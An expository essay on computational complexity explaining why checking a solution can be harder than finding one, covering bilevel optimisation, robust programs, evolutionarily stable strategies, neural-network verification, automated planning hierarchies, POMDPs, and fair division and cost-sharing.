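Robert Jeroslow proved in 1985 that programs with k decision-makers in sequence can be hard for the kth level of the polynomial hierarchy, according to *A Unified Framework for Multistage and Multilevel Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2021). But Christoph Grüne and Lasse Wulf, in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023), still knew of only a handful of completeness proofs for particular bilevel optimisation problems, compared with a huge number for NP.

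Grüne and colleagues replace case-by-case proofs with a general one. They noticed that many textbook reductions preserve the answer and also match parts of a solution to one problem with parts of a solution to the other. In the usual reduction from satisfiability to clique, for example, each choice of a variable's value corresponds to a choice of vertices. If an opponent forbids part of a solution to one problem, this correspondence determines which part to forbid in the other. They confirm this property for 26 classic NP-complete problems, including knapsack and the delivery round. For each of them, the version in which a leader removes elements and a follower looks for a solution among the rest is Σ₂P-complete. Further rounds of protecting and removing elements each raise the problem by one level of the polynomial hierarchy, and with no fixed limit on the number of rounds it is PSPACE-complete.

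If deciding whether the leader has a good choice is Σ₂P-complete, then checking a given choice is also hard. If every good choice had a short certificate that could be checked in polynomial time, the choice and its certificate together would be an NP certificate that a good choice exists. The Σ₂P-complete problem would then be in NP, and NP would equal coNP. So if NP ≠ coNP, no polynomial-time algorithm can verify the leader's good choices, even with short certificates.

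The check can be harder still. Suppose a dispatcher books some legs of a round in advance, an opponent then blocks some of the others, and the dispatcher completes the round with what is left. Checking the bookings means showing that *for every* permitted blockage *there is* a way to complete the round, which is a Π₂P question. Grüne and colleagues prove that deciding whether good bookings exist is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. If every bad set of bookings had a short certificate showing that it was bad, the check would be in coNP and the third level would collapse into the second.

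### Decisions for every scenario

The value of a robust solution depends on the worst scenario. For delivery rounds with road closures, finding a robust solution seemed to be a level harder than checking one, but this isn't always so.

Suppose a company stores fuel at several depots before it knows which roads will close, then ships the fuel on the roads that stay open. This is a two-stage robust linear program. According to *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (2026), deciding whether a safe early decision exists is Σ₂P-complete if that decision is discrete, as when each depot must be full or empty. If each depot can hold any amount up to capacity, the problem is only coNP-complete.

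The difference arises because the stock levels that can cope with a given closure form a convex region, meaning that if two sets of stock levels both work, so does any mixture of them. By Helly's theorem, if no stock levels can cope with every closure, then there is a group of 21 closures (one more than the number of depots) for which no stock levels can cope with all 21. That group is a short certificate for the answer "no", because a single linear program can confirm that no such stock levels exist. The argument fails when each depot must be full or empty, because a mixture of two different decisions leaves some depots partly full.

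### Strategies that resist invasion

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members meet in random pairs and receive payoffs that depend on their strategies. Write u(a, b) for the average payoff to a player of strategy a who meets a player of strategy b. A strategy σ is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every other strategy σ′,

either u(σ, σ) > u(σ′, σ), or u(σ, σ) = u(σ′, σ) and u(σ, σ′) > u(σ′, σ′).

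This means that a small group of invaders who play σ′ always does worse than the rest of the population, either against the majority or, if it ties there, in the rare meetings with other invaders.

Conitzer's *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (2018) illustrates the definition with the Hawk-Dove game. Two doves get 1 each, two hawks get −1 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. If the population plays hawk half the time, every strategy earns ½ against it. But against an invader who plays dove with probability p, the population's strategy earns 2(p − ½)² more than the invader's strategy earns against itself. This difference is positive unless p = ½, so the mixed strategy is stable.

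With two pure strategies, checking that σ is evolutionarily stable takes a little algebra. In general, an invader may mix any number of strategies, so the check means finding the sign of a quadratic expression over all the mixtures that tie with σ. This is the same difficulty that copositivity posed for checking local minima, and checking evolutionary stability is also coNP-complete. By contrast, checking whether σ is in Nash equilibrium with itself is easy, because one only has to confirm that no pure strategy earns more against σ than σ does. Avramopoulos (2015) shows in *On the computational complexity of evolution* that the stability check remains coNP-complete even if both players always receive the same payoff.

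Conitzer proved that deciding whether a game *has* an evolutionarily stable strategy is Σ₂P-complete. In the proof, the possible invaders are groups of vertices in a network, and two invaders earn a payoff from meeting each other only if they are different, linked vertices. When the m vertices of a clique all appear equally often, this happens with probability 1 − 1/m, so larger cliques earn more. Conitzer sets the payoffs so that only cliques of at least k vertices can invade. The population's strategy determines which part of the network the invaders can use, and the strategy is stable if that part has no clique of size k.

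Conitzer sees some irony in this, because evolutionary stability is supposed to describe equilibria that a simple process might reach. But games that arise in practice may have extra structure that makes the check easier. With more than two players, the check gets harder, as far as anyone knows. Blanc and Hansen (2022) show in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* that it is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of claims that some condition on polynomials holds for all real numbers.

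### Neural-network controllers

A neural network that controls a machine might have to meet a specification such as "brake whenever the obstacle is closer than 10 metres". The network violates the specification if some permitted input produces a forbidden output. Deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for networks of *ReLU* units, which output max(0, x) for a weighted sum x of their inputs. Checking that the network always meets the specification is therefore coNP-complete.

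*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), which also repairs flaws in earlier proofs, traces the difficulty to the ReLU units rather than the infinite number of inputs. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its input. Once someone fixes which units are on, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can search all the network inputs that give this pattern. The difficulty comes from the number of patterns, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 units.

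The problem remains NP-complete for networks with only one layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is also NP-complete for deep networks with layers of only four units, so restricting the depth or the width alone doesn't make checking easy. The same work shows that a network of this width can carry out any computation if its output is repeatedly fed back as its input, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a network will ever reach a forbidden state. Even for networks that store numbers with a limited number of bits, as real hardware does, checking specifications about individual bits is PSPACE-hard, according to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023).

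### What simulation can settle

An engineer might reply that nobody needs to know a success probability to the last digit, and that a computer can simply simulate the plan many times. For plans with random outcomes this is largely right. If a plan succeeds with probability p, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the success rate in n independent runs differs from p by ε or more:

Pr(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

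For an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, n must be at least ln(200) ÷ 0.0002, or about 26,500 runs. This number is the same for a beach problem with 4 states and a problem with 2¹⁰⁰ states.

This doesn't contradict the hardness results, which depend on tiny differences. With 100 coin tosses, if one plan succeeds in exactly half the outcomes and another succeeds in one more, their success probabilities differ by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and simulation would need roughly 2²⁰⁰ runs to tell them apart. The hardness result for the fuel problem also concerns exponentially small errors. Hanasusanto and colleagues note that sampling can solve many two-stage programs to within 10% or even 1%. Simulation therefore provides a tolerant check like the one for knapsack, but with a small chance of a wrong answer.

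Where simulation works, checking a plan is again easier than finding one. Suppose the planner sets the variables of a Max-3SAT formula, and the plan succeeds if a clause then picked at random is true. The plan's success probability is the fraction of clauses it satisfies. A few thousand runs easily distinguish a plan that always succeeds from one that succeeds 88% of the time. But Håstad's theorem shows that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a plan that succeeds noticeably more than 7/8 of the time, even when a perfect plan exists.

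A planner who simulates many plans and keeps the one with the best score needs more runs per plan than one who tests a single plan, because the best score may be due to luck. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 96,000 runs per plan are enough to keep the errors for a million plans all below 0.01 with 99% confidence.

Checking for rare failures takes far more runs. If a system fails once in a million runs on average, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3 million runs. An engineer therefore needs about that many runs, all without a failure, to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. A system with half that failure rate would pass this test only 22% of the time.

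Random sampling is a poor way to find worst cases. If exactly one of the 2 × 10¹⁶ sets of ten road closures makes a round fail, a million random sets have about a one in 20 billion chance of including it. The same problem arises when searching for a successful invader, a follower's best reply or the one input on which a controller fails to brake, unless something better than chance guides the search.

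Some two-stage programs optimise an average but also impose a worst-case condition, allowing an early decision only if it leaves a workable follow-up in every possible outcome, however unlikely. Hanasusanto and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal decision is then NP-hard even at moderate accuracy, where the allowed error shrinks only polynomially as the problem grows. A simulation could estimate an excellent average for a decision without sampling the outcome that rules it out.

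## Checking plans in classical, uncertain and adversarial settings

In the beach problem, chance made plans hard to evaluate. If every action has a predictable outcome, anyone can check a plan by going through it step by step. Finding a plan can still be harder than any problem in NP, as far as anyone knows, because the shortest plan may be far longer than the description of the task. Once the planner must deal with an unknown starting state, a teammate or an opponent, even a short plan may be hard to check.

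### Running a plan

A *classical planning task* consists of facts that may be true or false, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and effects, which make some facts true and others false.

Suppose a van and a parcel are at a depot, and the parcel has to reach a shop. The action "load" requires the van and the parcel to be at the depot. It makes "the parcel is in the van" true and "the parcel is at the depot" false. With similar actions for driving and unloading, "load, drive, unload" is a plan. To check it, a checker lists the starting facts, then goes through the actions in order, confirming each action's preconditions and updating the facts. The sequence "drive, load, unload" fails at its second action because the van has already left the depot. The work of checking a plan is roughly proportional to its length.

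A task with n facts can have 2ⁿ states, and a plan may have to visit a large share of them. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player must move a tower of n discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the other n − 1 must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must all move again. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 in total. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, and sixty-four would take 585 billion years at one move a second.

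Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, get the same growth from a binary counter with n facts and n actions. Action i turns bit i on and all the lower bits off, and it requires bit i to be off and the lower bits to be on. The only plan for counting from 0 to 16 is

1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 5.

The discs in the shortest Hanoi solution move in the same order.

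Whether a plan counts as long depends on how the task is written. Helmert (2001), in *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation and Manipulation Domains*, describes a robot that carries balls from one room to another. If the task description lists every ball, the plan is only polynomially longer than the description. If it gives just the number of balls, a million can be written in seven digits, but the plan needs at least two million actions to pick up and put down every ball.

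### Deciding whether a plan exists

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a classical planning task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. A task with 100 facts shows why a modest amount of memory is enough. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ actions. In *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning and Scheduling*, Rintanen (2016) describes an algorithm that tries every state as a possible halfway point and checks each half in the same way, with a limit of 2⁹⁹ actions. After 100 halvings, it only has to check whether a single action leads from one state to another. The algorithm stores about 100 halfway states of 100 bits each at any moment and never writes the plan down, but its running time is enormous.

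The hardness proof turns a machine's computation into a planning task. The facts describe the contents of the machine's memory, and each action carries out one step of the computation. A plan exists exactly when the machine reaches an accepting state.

A plan can be checked in time proportional to its length, but a plan of exponential length is too long to be an NP certificate. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, point out that if NP ≠ PSPACE, every PSPACE-complete problem has infinitely many instances whose certificates are all either too long or too hard to check. They also study planning with a limit of k actions, where k is written in unary, as k strokes. The input is then at least as long as any allowed plan, and deciding whether such a plan exists becomes NP-complete. Rintanen notes that real-world plans often have polynomial length, which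 puts the search for them in NP.

### Short descriptions of long plans

Like the Hanoi solution, the counter's plan has a short recursive description. Let M₁ stand for action 1, M₂ for "M₁, action 2, M₁", M₃ for "M₂, action 3, M₂", and so on. A hundred such lines describe a plan of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 actions. To check the plan without writing it out, a verifier can work out once what each line requires and what it changes. M₃, for example, requires the lowest three bits to be off and turns them all on.

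If every solvable task had a plan with a description like this, the description would be a short certificate that a plan exists. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *Limits for Compact Representations of Plans*, prove that NP would then equal PSPACE. Their result covers every notation that lets a reader generate the actions in order quickly enough and a verifier check the plan in polynomial time.

Finding even the first action of a plan is hard. Bäckström and Jonsson turn any formula into a task that always has a plan, whose first action must be either "commit to satisfiable" or "commit to unsatisfiable". After the first commitment, the plan must set the variables and check that every clause is true. After the second, it must go through all the assignments and identify a false clause under each. For a formula with 50 variables, the plan for "unsatisfiable" has more than 2 × 10¹⁵ actions. But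 a fast algorithm that finds only the first action of some plan, for every solvable task, would decide satisfiability and prove that P = NP.

A counting argument shows, without relying on any conjecture, that most long plans have no short description. Bäckström and Jonsson add a switch to the counter, and each action can leave the switch on or off. An n-bit counter then has 2^(2ⁿ − 1) different shortest plans. With 10 bits, it takes 1,023 binary digits to identify one of them, and each further bit roughly doubles that number. The argument does not settle whether every solvable task has at least *one* plan with a short description.

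### Is this plan the shortest?

The fallback construction works for plans too. Suppose a formula has 20 variables and 80 clauses. Each variable starts undecided, and the planner can set it to true or false once. If a variable's value satisfies a clause, another action can mark that clause. The goal is to mark all 80 clauses, which takes at most 100 actions if the formula is satisfiable and is impossible otherwise. We then add a chain of 101 new actions that must be done in order, the last of which marks every clause. The chain is a valid plan, and it is the shortest exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

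Any plan shorter than the chain has at most 100 actions, so it is a short refutation. This puts the check in coNP, and the construction makes it coNP-complete. Lin, Olz and colleagues reach the same result in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* by observing that only the length of the given plan matters. A plan with 101 actions is the shortest if and only if no plan has 100 or fewer. They also show that checking whether a plan is within some number of actions of the shortest is no easier in general.

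Even telling whether a plan contains unnecessary actions can be hard. Testing each action separately is easy, but some actions are redundant only as a group, such as a drive to a town and the drive back. Lin and colleagues report that deciding whether any set of actions can be removed from a plan without breaking it is NP-complete.

Some properties of a planning task also remain hard to check when a shortest plan is known. One search method keeps a newly reached state only if it is the first to make some combination of at most k facts true. For fixed k, the method takes polynomial time, and it finds a shortest plan if a number called the task's *width* is at most k. Nguyen (2026), in *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan*, proves that checking this condition is coNP-complete for each fixed k, even when the only shortest plan is given. When k is part of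 the input, the check is Σ₂P-complete. The check is hard because exponentially many other action sequences may reach the goal just one step later, and the states they pass through affect the width.

### Is this plan the cheapest?

The coNP argument fails when actions have costs. Suppose a crane can move a whole tower of 100 discs in one action for 2¹⁰⁰ euros, while moving a single disc by hand costs €1. The plan "use the crane" has one action, and its cost takes only 31 digits to write. Moving the discs by hand is €1 cheaper, but that plan has about 10³⁰ moves, so it is too long to serve as a short refutation.

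Lin and colleagues count actions rather than costs, but the fallback construction also works for costs. Suppose every action in a classical task with n facts has a cost of 1, and we add an action that reaches the goal at once for a cost of 2ⁿ. If the original task has a plan, it has one with fewer than 2ⁿ actions, so the plan that uses only the added action is cheapest exactly when the original task has no plan. Checking that a plan is cheapest is therefore PSPACE-hard. It is also PSPACE-complete, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can search for a cheaper plan while keeping a running total.

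Checking a single action is then as hard as deciding whether the original task has a plan. If every optimal plan had a short certificate of optimality, NP would equal PSPACE. The assumption needed, NP ≠ PSPACE, is weaker than NP ≠ coNP, because NP = PSPACE would imply NP = coNP.

In the closest result by Lin and colleagues, a modeller knows the length of a plan but doesn't write the plan out. Checking that no plan is shorter is then PSPACE-complete, because the length may have many digits.

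Most planning software reads tasks in *lifted* form, which uses templates such as "drive from x to y", whereas a *grounded* task lists a separate action for every pair of places. When templates have many variables, the grounded version can be exponentially longer, and deciding whether a lifted task has a plan is EXPSPACE-complete. Rintanen notes that this complexity class is higher than the one for grounded tasks because the lifted description is shorter. For the same underlying graph of states, the worst-case running time is about the same in either form.

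Checking an explicit plan for a lifted task still takes polynomial time, since each action only has to be matched to its template. Checking that the plan is the shortest is still coNP-complete. But deciding whether a lifted task has a plan of at most k actions, with k written in decimal, is NEXP-complete. Checking that a plan has the lowest total cost is therefore coNEXP-complete, as can be shown by adding an action that reaches the goal directly at cost k + 1. The class coNEXP relates to NEXP as coNP does to NP.

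### Plans that must follow recipes

In *hierarchical planning*, a plan must reach the goal and come from a set of recipes, or *methods*, that break large tasks into smaller ones. For example, a company might require "deliver a parcel" to consist of loading, driving, unloading and getting a signature. To check a plan from its list of actions alone, a clerk has to work out which methods could have produced it, and steps from different methods may be mixed together.

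Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, prove that this check is NP-complete, even for a sequence of actions that anyone can see is executable. Their proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asked for cameras at junctions so that every road has a camera on at least one end. In their example, a town has five junctions, six roads and three cameras. The plan to be checked mentions each junction six times, which makes 30 actions. The recipes have to account for all 30:

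- Two "no camera" tasks each use up all six mentions of one junction.
- Six "road" tasks each use up one mention of a junction at either end of the road.
- Filler tasks use up the remaining 12 mentions.

A road task can use only a junction that the "no camera" tasks have not used, so the plan is valid exactly when three cameras are enough. The actions have no preconditions or effects, so all the difficulty comes from reconstructing the recipes.

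Planning software can make checking easier by recording which recipe produced each action, because that record is a short certificate. Checking is also easy if every recipe fixes the order of its steps and a grounded description lists all the recipes, because it then amounts to parsing a sentence with a context-free grammar, as compilers do with programs.

A fixed order doesn't make checking easier in lifted form. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) proves that checking a plan is EXP-complete, even when the plan has no actions. Some recipes let a task vanish, for example when a parcel is already at its destination, so checking an empty plan means deciding whether the initial task can vanish completely. The proof encodes a machine's memory in the blanks of a task and the machine's steps as recipes, so that the task can vanish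 exactly when the machine accepts. If every recipe leaves at least one task, the check is only PSPACE-complete. That condition held in 19 of the 35 hierarchical domains in a 2023 planning competition.

Finding hierarchical plans is harder still, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether one exists. An exhaustive search will eventually find a plan if there is one.

### Plans for an unknown start

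A robot with no sensors starts in an unknown cell of a ten-cell corridor. The plan "move left nine times" takes it to the left-hand end wherever it starts. Finding a sequence of actions that works from every possible start is called *conformant planning*.

A clerk can check the corridor plan by running it from all ten cells. With 100 unknown facts there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible starts, but a single start from which the plan fails refutes it, so the check is in coNP. A reduction from unsatisfiability shows that it is coNP-complete. Let each start be an assignment to the variables of a formula and, for each clause, give the plan an action that raises a flag if the clause is false. If the goal is to raise the flag, the plan works from every start exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

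Deciding whether a conformant plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. The planner must track the set of states the robot might be in. With 10 facts there are 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ possible sets of states, so the shortest plan may be extremely long.

Limiting the length of the plan brings the problem down to Σ₂P, because the question becomes whether *there is* a short sequence that works *for all* starts. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (Lang and Zanuttini, 2013) includes this case in its survey of results. By the fallback construction, checking that a conformant plan is the shortest is Π₂P-complete. A shorter sequence no longer refutes the claim unless it is also shown to work from every start.

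### Programs that depend on what the agent knows

Lang and Zanuttini mainly study plans with instructions such as "if you don't know whether this component works, test it". In their example, a machine has three components, at least one of components 2 and 3 is broken, and component 1 works only if both of them do. Following the plan, the agent goes through the components in order, testing any whose condition it doesn't know and repairing any it knows to be broken. It repairs component 1 without a test, because the facts imply that it is broken. Then it tests component 2. If component 2 works, component 3 must be broken, so the agent repairs it without a test.

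These *knowledge-based programs* can be exponentially shorter than plans that branch only on the latest test result, but the agent executing them has to work out what it knows at each branch. Checking a program requires the same reasoning across every possible run, and determining what the agent knows at a single branch can itself be a coNP problem. Lang and Zanuttini proved in 2012 that checking a loop-free program is Π₂P-complete.

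With loops, the check is EXPSPACE-complete. An ordinary program that tracks n facts and always stops can't run for much more than 2ⁿ steps, because it would then repeat an earlier situation and loop forever. A knowledge-based program can also use its current set of possible states as memory. Lang and Zanuttini describe programs of polynomial size that run for 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 steps before stopping. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ steps.

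Checking a program with loops is as hard as deciding whether a program within a given size limit exists, since both problems are EXPSPACE-complete. Lang and Zanuttini prove this by turning the check into a search. Given a program and a task, they build a new task that only programs behaving like the given one could solve. Taking an action out of order makes a fact that the goal requires false, and running a test out of order reveals a fact that the agent must not learn. The new task then has a solution exactly when the given program solves the original task.

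### Hidden information, teams and opponents

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, adds chance and rewards to hidden information. The agent sees only part of the situation, and its strategy must specify an action after every sequence of observations. If the task lists its states explicitly, evaluating a strategy takes time polynomial in its length when written out. With compact descriptions, evaluation is PP-hard, as in the sand castle example. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether a good strategy exists within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when the states are listed explicitly.

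The problem gets harder with a second agent on the same side. Suppose two drivers work together but can't communicate, and each sees one of two signals at every step. After 20 steps, each driver may have seen any of about a million sequences, and a strategy has to cover them all. Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved that deciding whether a team has a good joint strategy within a time limit is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. A driver working alone could find the best action for each sequence separately, but in a team the best action depends on what the other driver would do after signals the first never sees, so the two drivers' strategies have to be chosen together.

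Checking the tables is much easier relative to their size. The clerk considers every pair of sequences, about 10¹² for 20 steps, which is only the square of the length of one table. A better pair of tables would be no longer than the pair being checked, so the optimality check is in coNP when the length of the tables counts as part of the input.

For a POMDP without a time limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this by a reduction from probabilistic automata. A plan that does exceed that probability is still easy to recognise, since a checker can calculate how often it succeeds. But it can be impossible to certify that *no* plan does better than a given one. Suppose a POMDP also offers a gamble, available only at the start, that succeeds with exactly the given probability and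 otherwise ends in failure. Taking the gamble is optimal exactly when no other plan has a higher probability of success. If every true claim of optimality had a certificate, of any length, an algorithm could search all plans and all certificates in parallel until it found either a better plan or a certificate that the gamble is optimal. Since no algorithm can decide this in every case, some optimal one-step plans have no certificate of optimality. Rintanen notes that practical POMDP algorithms don't prove optimality.

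A plan against an opponent has to cover every reply the opponent could make, as in the earlier example of chess on an n × n board, which Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved EXP-complete in 1981. Rintanen explains that a robot can't avoid the complexity of planning by choosing only its next action and thinking again after each step, because choosing a good next action requires knowing that a complete plan starting with that action exists.

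### Results that need no assumption

Many of the results above depend on conjectures such as NP ≠ coNP. But some complexity classes are known to differ, because the *hierarchy theorems* prove that enough extra time or memory always makes new problems solvable.

The proof that P ≠ EXP uses a program D that takes the text of another program, runs that program with its own text as input for up to 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text, and gives the opposite answer. D takes roughly exponential time. Suppose some polynomial-time program Q always gave the same answers as D. If Q's text is too short, we can add comments until 2ⁿ steps are enough for Q to finish. Given this text, D runs Q to the end and gives the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption.

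A similar argument about memory proves that PSPACE ≠ EXPSPACE. Cook proved in 1972 that NP ≠ NEXP, which is harder to prove because a machine that guesses certificates can't simply reverse its answer.

NP lies inside PSPACE, so no EXPSPACE-hard problem is in NP. Therefore, in any notation for conformant plans, some solvable tasks have no plan that is both short and quick to check. The same reasoning applies to a team's joint strategies, because NP ≠ NEXP. Bäckström and Jonsson had to assume that NP ≠ PSPACE to prove the corresponding result for classical tasks.

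A knowledge-based program with loops can be short and reach the goal on every run, yet have no polynomial-length proof of this that a verifier could check quickly. Lang and Zanuttini show that loops make some programs shorter. If loop-free programs could always be nearly as short, programs with loops could be checked in polynomial memory, which would contradict PSPACE ≠ EXPSPACE.

Lifted tasks with costs written in binary also have no short certificates that a plan is optimal. If they did, coNEXP would be contained in NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" answers, as in the certificate lemma, would then give NP = NEXP, which is false.

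EXP-hardness has a weaker consequence. It rules out polynomial-time unaided verifiers for lifted hierarchical plans, as it did for winning chess moves, but these claims might still have short certificates because nobody has proved that NP ≠ EXP. For grounded classical planning, the hierarchy theorems don't even rule out a fast algorithm for finding plans, because P and PSPACE might be equal.

The table compares the families. "Best" means lowest-cost where the row mentions binary costs, smallest for knowledge-based programs, most rewarding for teams, most likely to succeed for POMDPs, and shortest elsewhere. The column for checking that a plan is best applies to plans already known to work. The class 2-EXP contains the problems solvable in doubly exponential time, and Π₃P is the third-level class of the polynomial hierarchy whose questions begin with "for all".

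| Family | Finding a plan | Checking a given plan | Checking that it is the best | Assumption needed to rule out short certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, grounded, equal costs | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time | coNP-complete | existence: NP ≠ PSPACE; best: NP ≠ coNP |
| Classical, grounded, binary costs | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | NP ≠ PSPACE |
| Classical, lifted, equal costs | EXPSPACE-complete | polynomial time | coNP-complete | existence: none; best: NP ≠ coNP |
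| Classical, lifted, binary costs | EXPSPACE-complete | polynomial time | coNEXP-complete | none |
| Hierarchical, grounded | undecidable | NP-complete | coNP-complete | existence: none; best: NP ≠ coNP |
| Hierarchical, lifted | undecidable | EXP-complete | EXP-complete | existence: none; both checks: NP ≠ EXP |
| Unknown start, no observations | EXPSPACE-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂P-complete | existence: none; both checks: NP ≠ coNP |
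| Knowledge-based programs, no loops | 2-EXP-complete | Π₂P-complete | Π₃P-complete | existence: none; both checks: NP ≠ coNP |
| Knowledge-based programs with loops | 2-EXP-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | none |
| Team with hidden information, time limit | NEXP-complete | polynomial in the length of the tables | in coNP, counting the tables as input | existence: none |
| POMDP, no time limit | undecidable | polynomial time if the task lists every state | undecidable | none |
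| Chess on an n × n board | EXP-complete | EXP-complete for a single move | not applicable | NP ≠ EXP |

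## Tasks where producing a solution is easier than checking one

In every planning family above, finding a working plan was at least as hard as checking one. But finding a solution can be easier than checking one when a task has many good solutions and a simple method always finds one of them, while the checker has to judge whichever solution it is given.

### Dividing goods

Suppose two people share three items that can't be split, and each values a bundle at the sum of its items:

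| | Item a | Item b | Item c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

An allocation is *Pareto-optimal* if no other allocation makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Suppose agent 1 holds item a, worth 5 to her, and agent 2 holds items b and c, together worth 4 to him. Trading a for b alone would leave agent 1 with only 3, and giving an item away for nothing hurts the giver. But if they swap everything, agent 1's items are worth 6 to her and agent 2's are worth 5 to him, so the original allocation wasn't Pareto-optimal. None of the other six alternatives would improve on it in this way. With two agents and 40 items, there would be about a trillion allocations to consider.

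Giving each item to an agent who values it most produces a Pareto-optimal allocation without any search. This allocation makes the total value as large as possible. A change that helped one agent and hurt nobody would raise the total further, so no such change exists. Here b and c go to agent 1, and a can go to either agent.

*Three New Complexity Results for Resource Allocation Problems* (2008) proves that deciding whether a given allocation is Pareto-optimal is coNP-complete, a result that de Keijzer and colleagues published in 2009. In *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences*, Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2016) show that the problem is this hard even with two agents, by a reduction from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the numbers are 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, which add up to 30. Agent 2 holds one item for each number,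 worth that amount to both agents. Agent 1 holds one extra item, worth 15 to her and 15.5 to agent 2. The agents can gain only by trading the extra item for items worth exactly 15, because agent 1 would refuse less and agent 2 would refuse to give up 16 or more. Trading it for the 8 and the 7 leaves agent 1 with 15 and raises agent 2 from 30 to 30.5. In general, the original holdings are Pareto-optimal exactly when no equal split exists.

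With two agents, the check is hard only if the values have many digits, as with knapsack. With an unlimited number of agents, it is hard even if the values are small and everyone holds just two items. Aziz and colleagues also give fast checks for some special cases, such as when the agents use only two different values.

A program that finds a shortest round can also check whether any given round is shortest, by comparing the two lengths. This method fails for Pareto-optimal allocations, because they can differ without one being better than the other. In the example, one gives the agents 6 and 5 and another gives them 3 and 7. Knowing one of them is therefore little help in checking whether a third allocation is Pareto-optimal.

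The same argument applies when a program must start from the current holdings and return a Pareto-optimal allocation in which nobody loses. The holdings were already Pareto-optimal exactly when nobody gains. Aziz and colleagues use this argument to show that finding such a reallocation is NP-hard, even though a Pareto-optimal allocation is easy to find when nobody owns the goods yet.

Production also becomes hard if the allocation must be *envy-free*, meaning that nobody prefers another person's bundle. In *Fair and Efficient Allocations*, Bu and Tao (2026) study the problem of deciding whether an allocation that is both envy-free and Pareto-optimal exists. With two agents the problem is only NP-complete, even though checking Pareto-optimality is coNP-complete. An agent is then free of envy exactly when she values her bundle at half the total or more, so a change that doesn't make her worse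 off can't make her envious. Making Pareto improvements to an envy-free allocation until none remain therefore gives one that is both envy-free and Pareto-optimal. This means any envy-free allocation certifies that such an allocation exists, even if it isn't Pareto-optimal itself. With more agents, making one person better off can make another envious, and Bu and Tao prove that the problem is Σ₂P-complete even for a fixed number of agents.

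The easy method also depends on adding up values. *Simultaneously Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Items Across Multiple Dimensions* (2026) considers items that people value in several respects. If the score in each respect is the worst-off agent's value, finding an allocation that is Pareto-optimal for those scores is NP-hard even with two respects.

### Sharing the cost of a network

Three towns want to connect to a power station. The possible links cost, in millions of euros:

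| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| A | | 3 | 6 |
| B | | | 4 |

The cheapest network runs from the station to A, then to B, then to C, and costs 17. A way of dividing this cost is *stable*, or in the *core*, if no group of towns pays more than it would cost the group to connect itself. Suppose A pays nothing, B pays 8 and C pays 9. Each town pays less than its own link to the station would cost. But B and C together pay 17 and could connect themselves for 12 + 4 = 16, so the division is not stable.

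Charles Bird proposed a rule in 1976 that always gives a stable division. Each town pays for the first link on its route to the station, so A pays 10, B pays 3 and C pays 4. To see why no group can object, suppose a group builds its own network, and add the first link of every town outside the group. Each outside town can follow these links until it reaches the station or a member of the group, so every town is connected. This combined network can't cost less than the cheapest network for all the towns, so the group's own network costs at least as much as its members pay under Bird's rule.

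Checking someone else's division of a network's cost among towns is coNP-complete, as Faigle, Kern, Fekete and Hochstättler proved in 1997. Any group of towns that overpays is enough to refute the division, because the cheapest network for a given group is quick to compute, but finding such a group is hard. A town that pays little adds little to the payments the group would save by leaving, but it may make the group's own network cheaper by serving as a junction, and choosing the best junctions is a classic NP-hard problem.

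Prices can also produce stable divisions. In Guillermo Owen's *linear production games* (1975), players pool resources, and a linear program determines the most that each group could earn from its own resources. Solving the dual program for the whole pool gives each resource a price at which no activity earns more than its inputs cost. Paying the players for their resources at these prices distributes exactly what the pool earns, and no group could earn more on its own.

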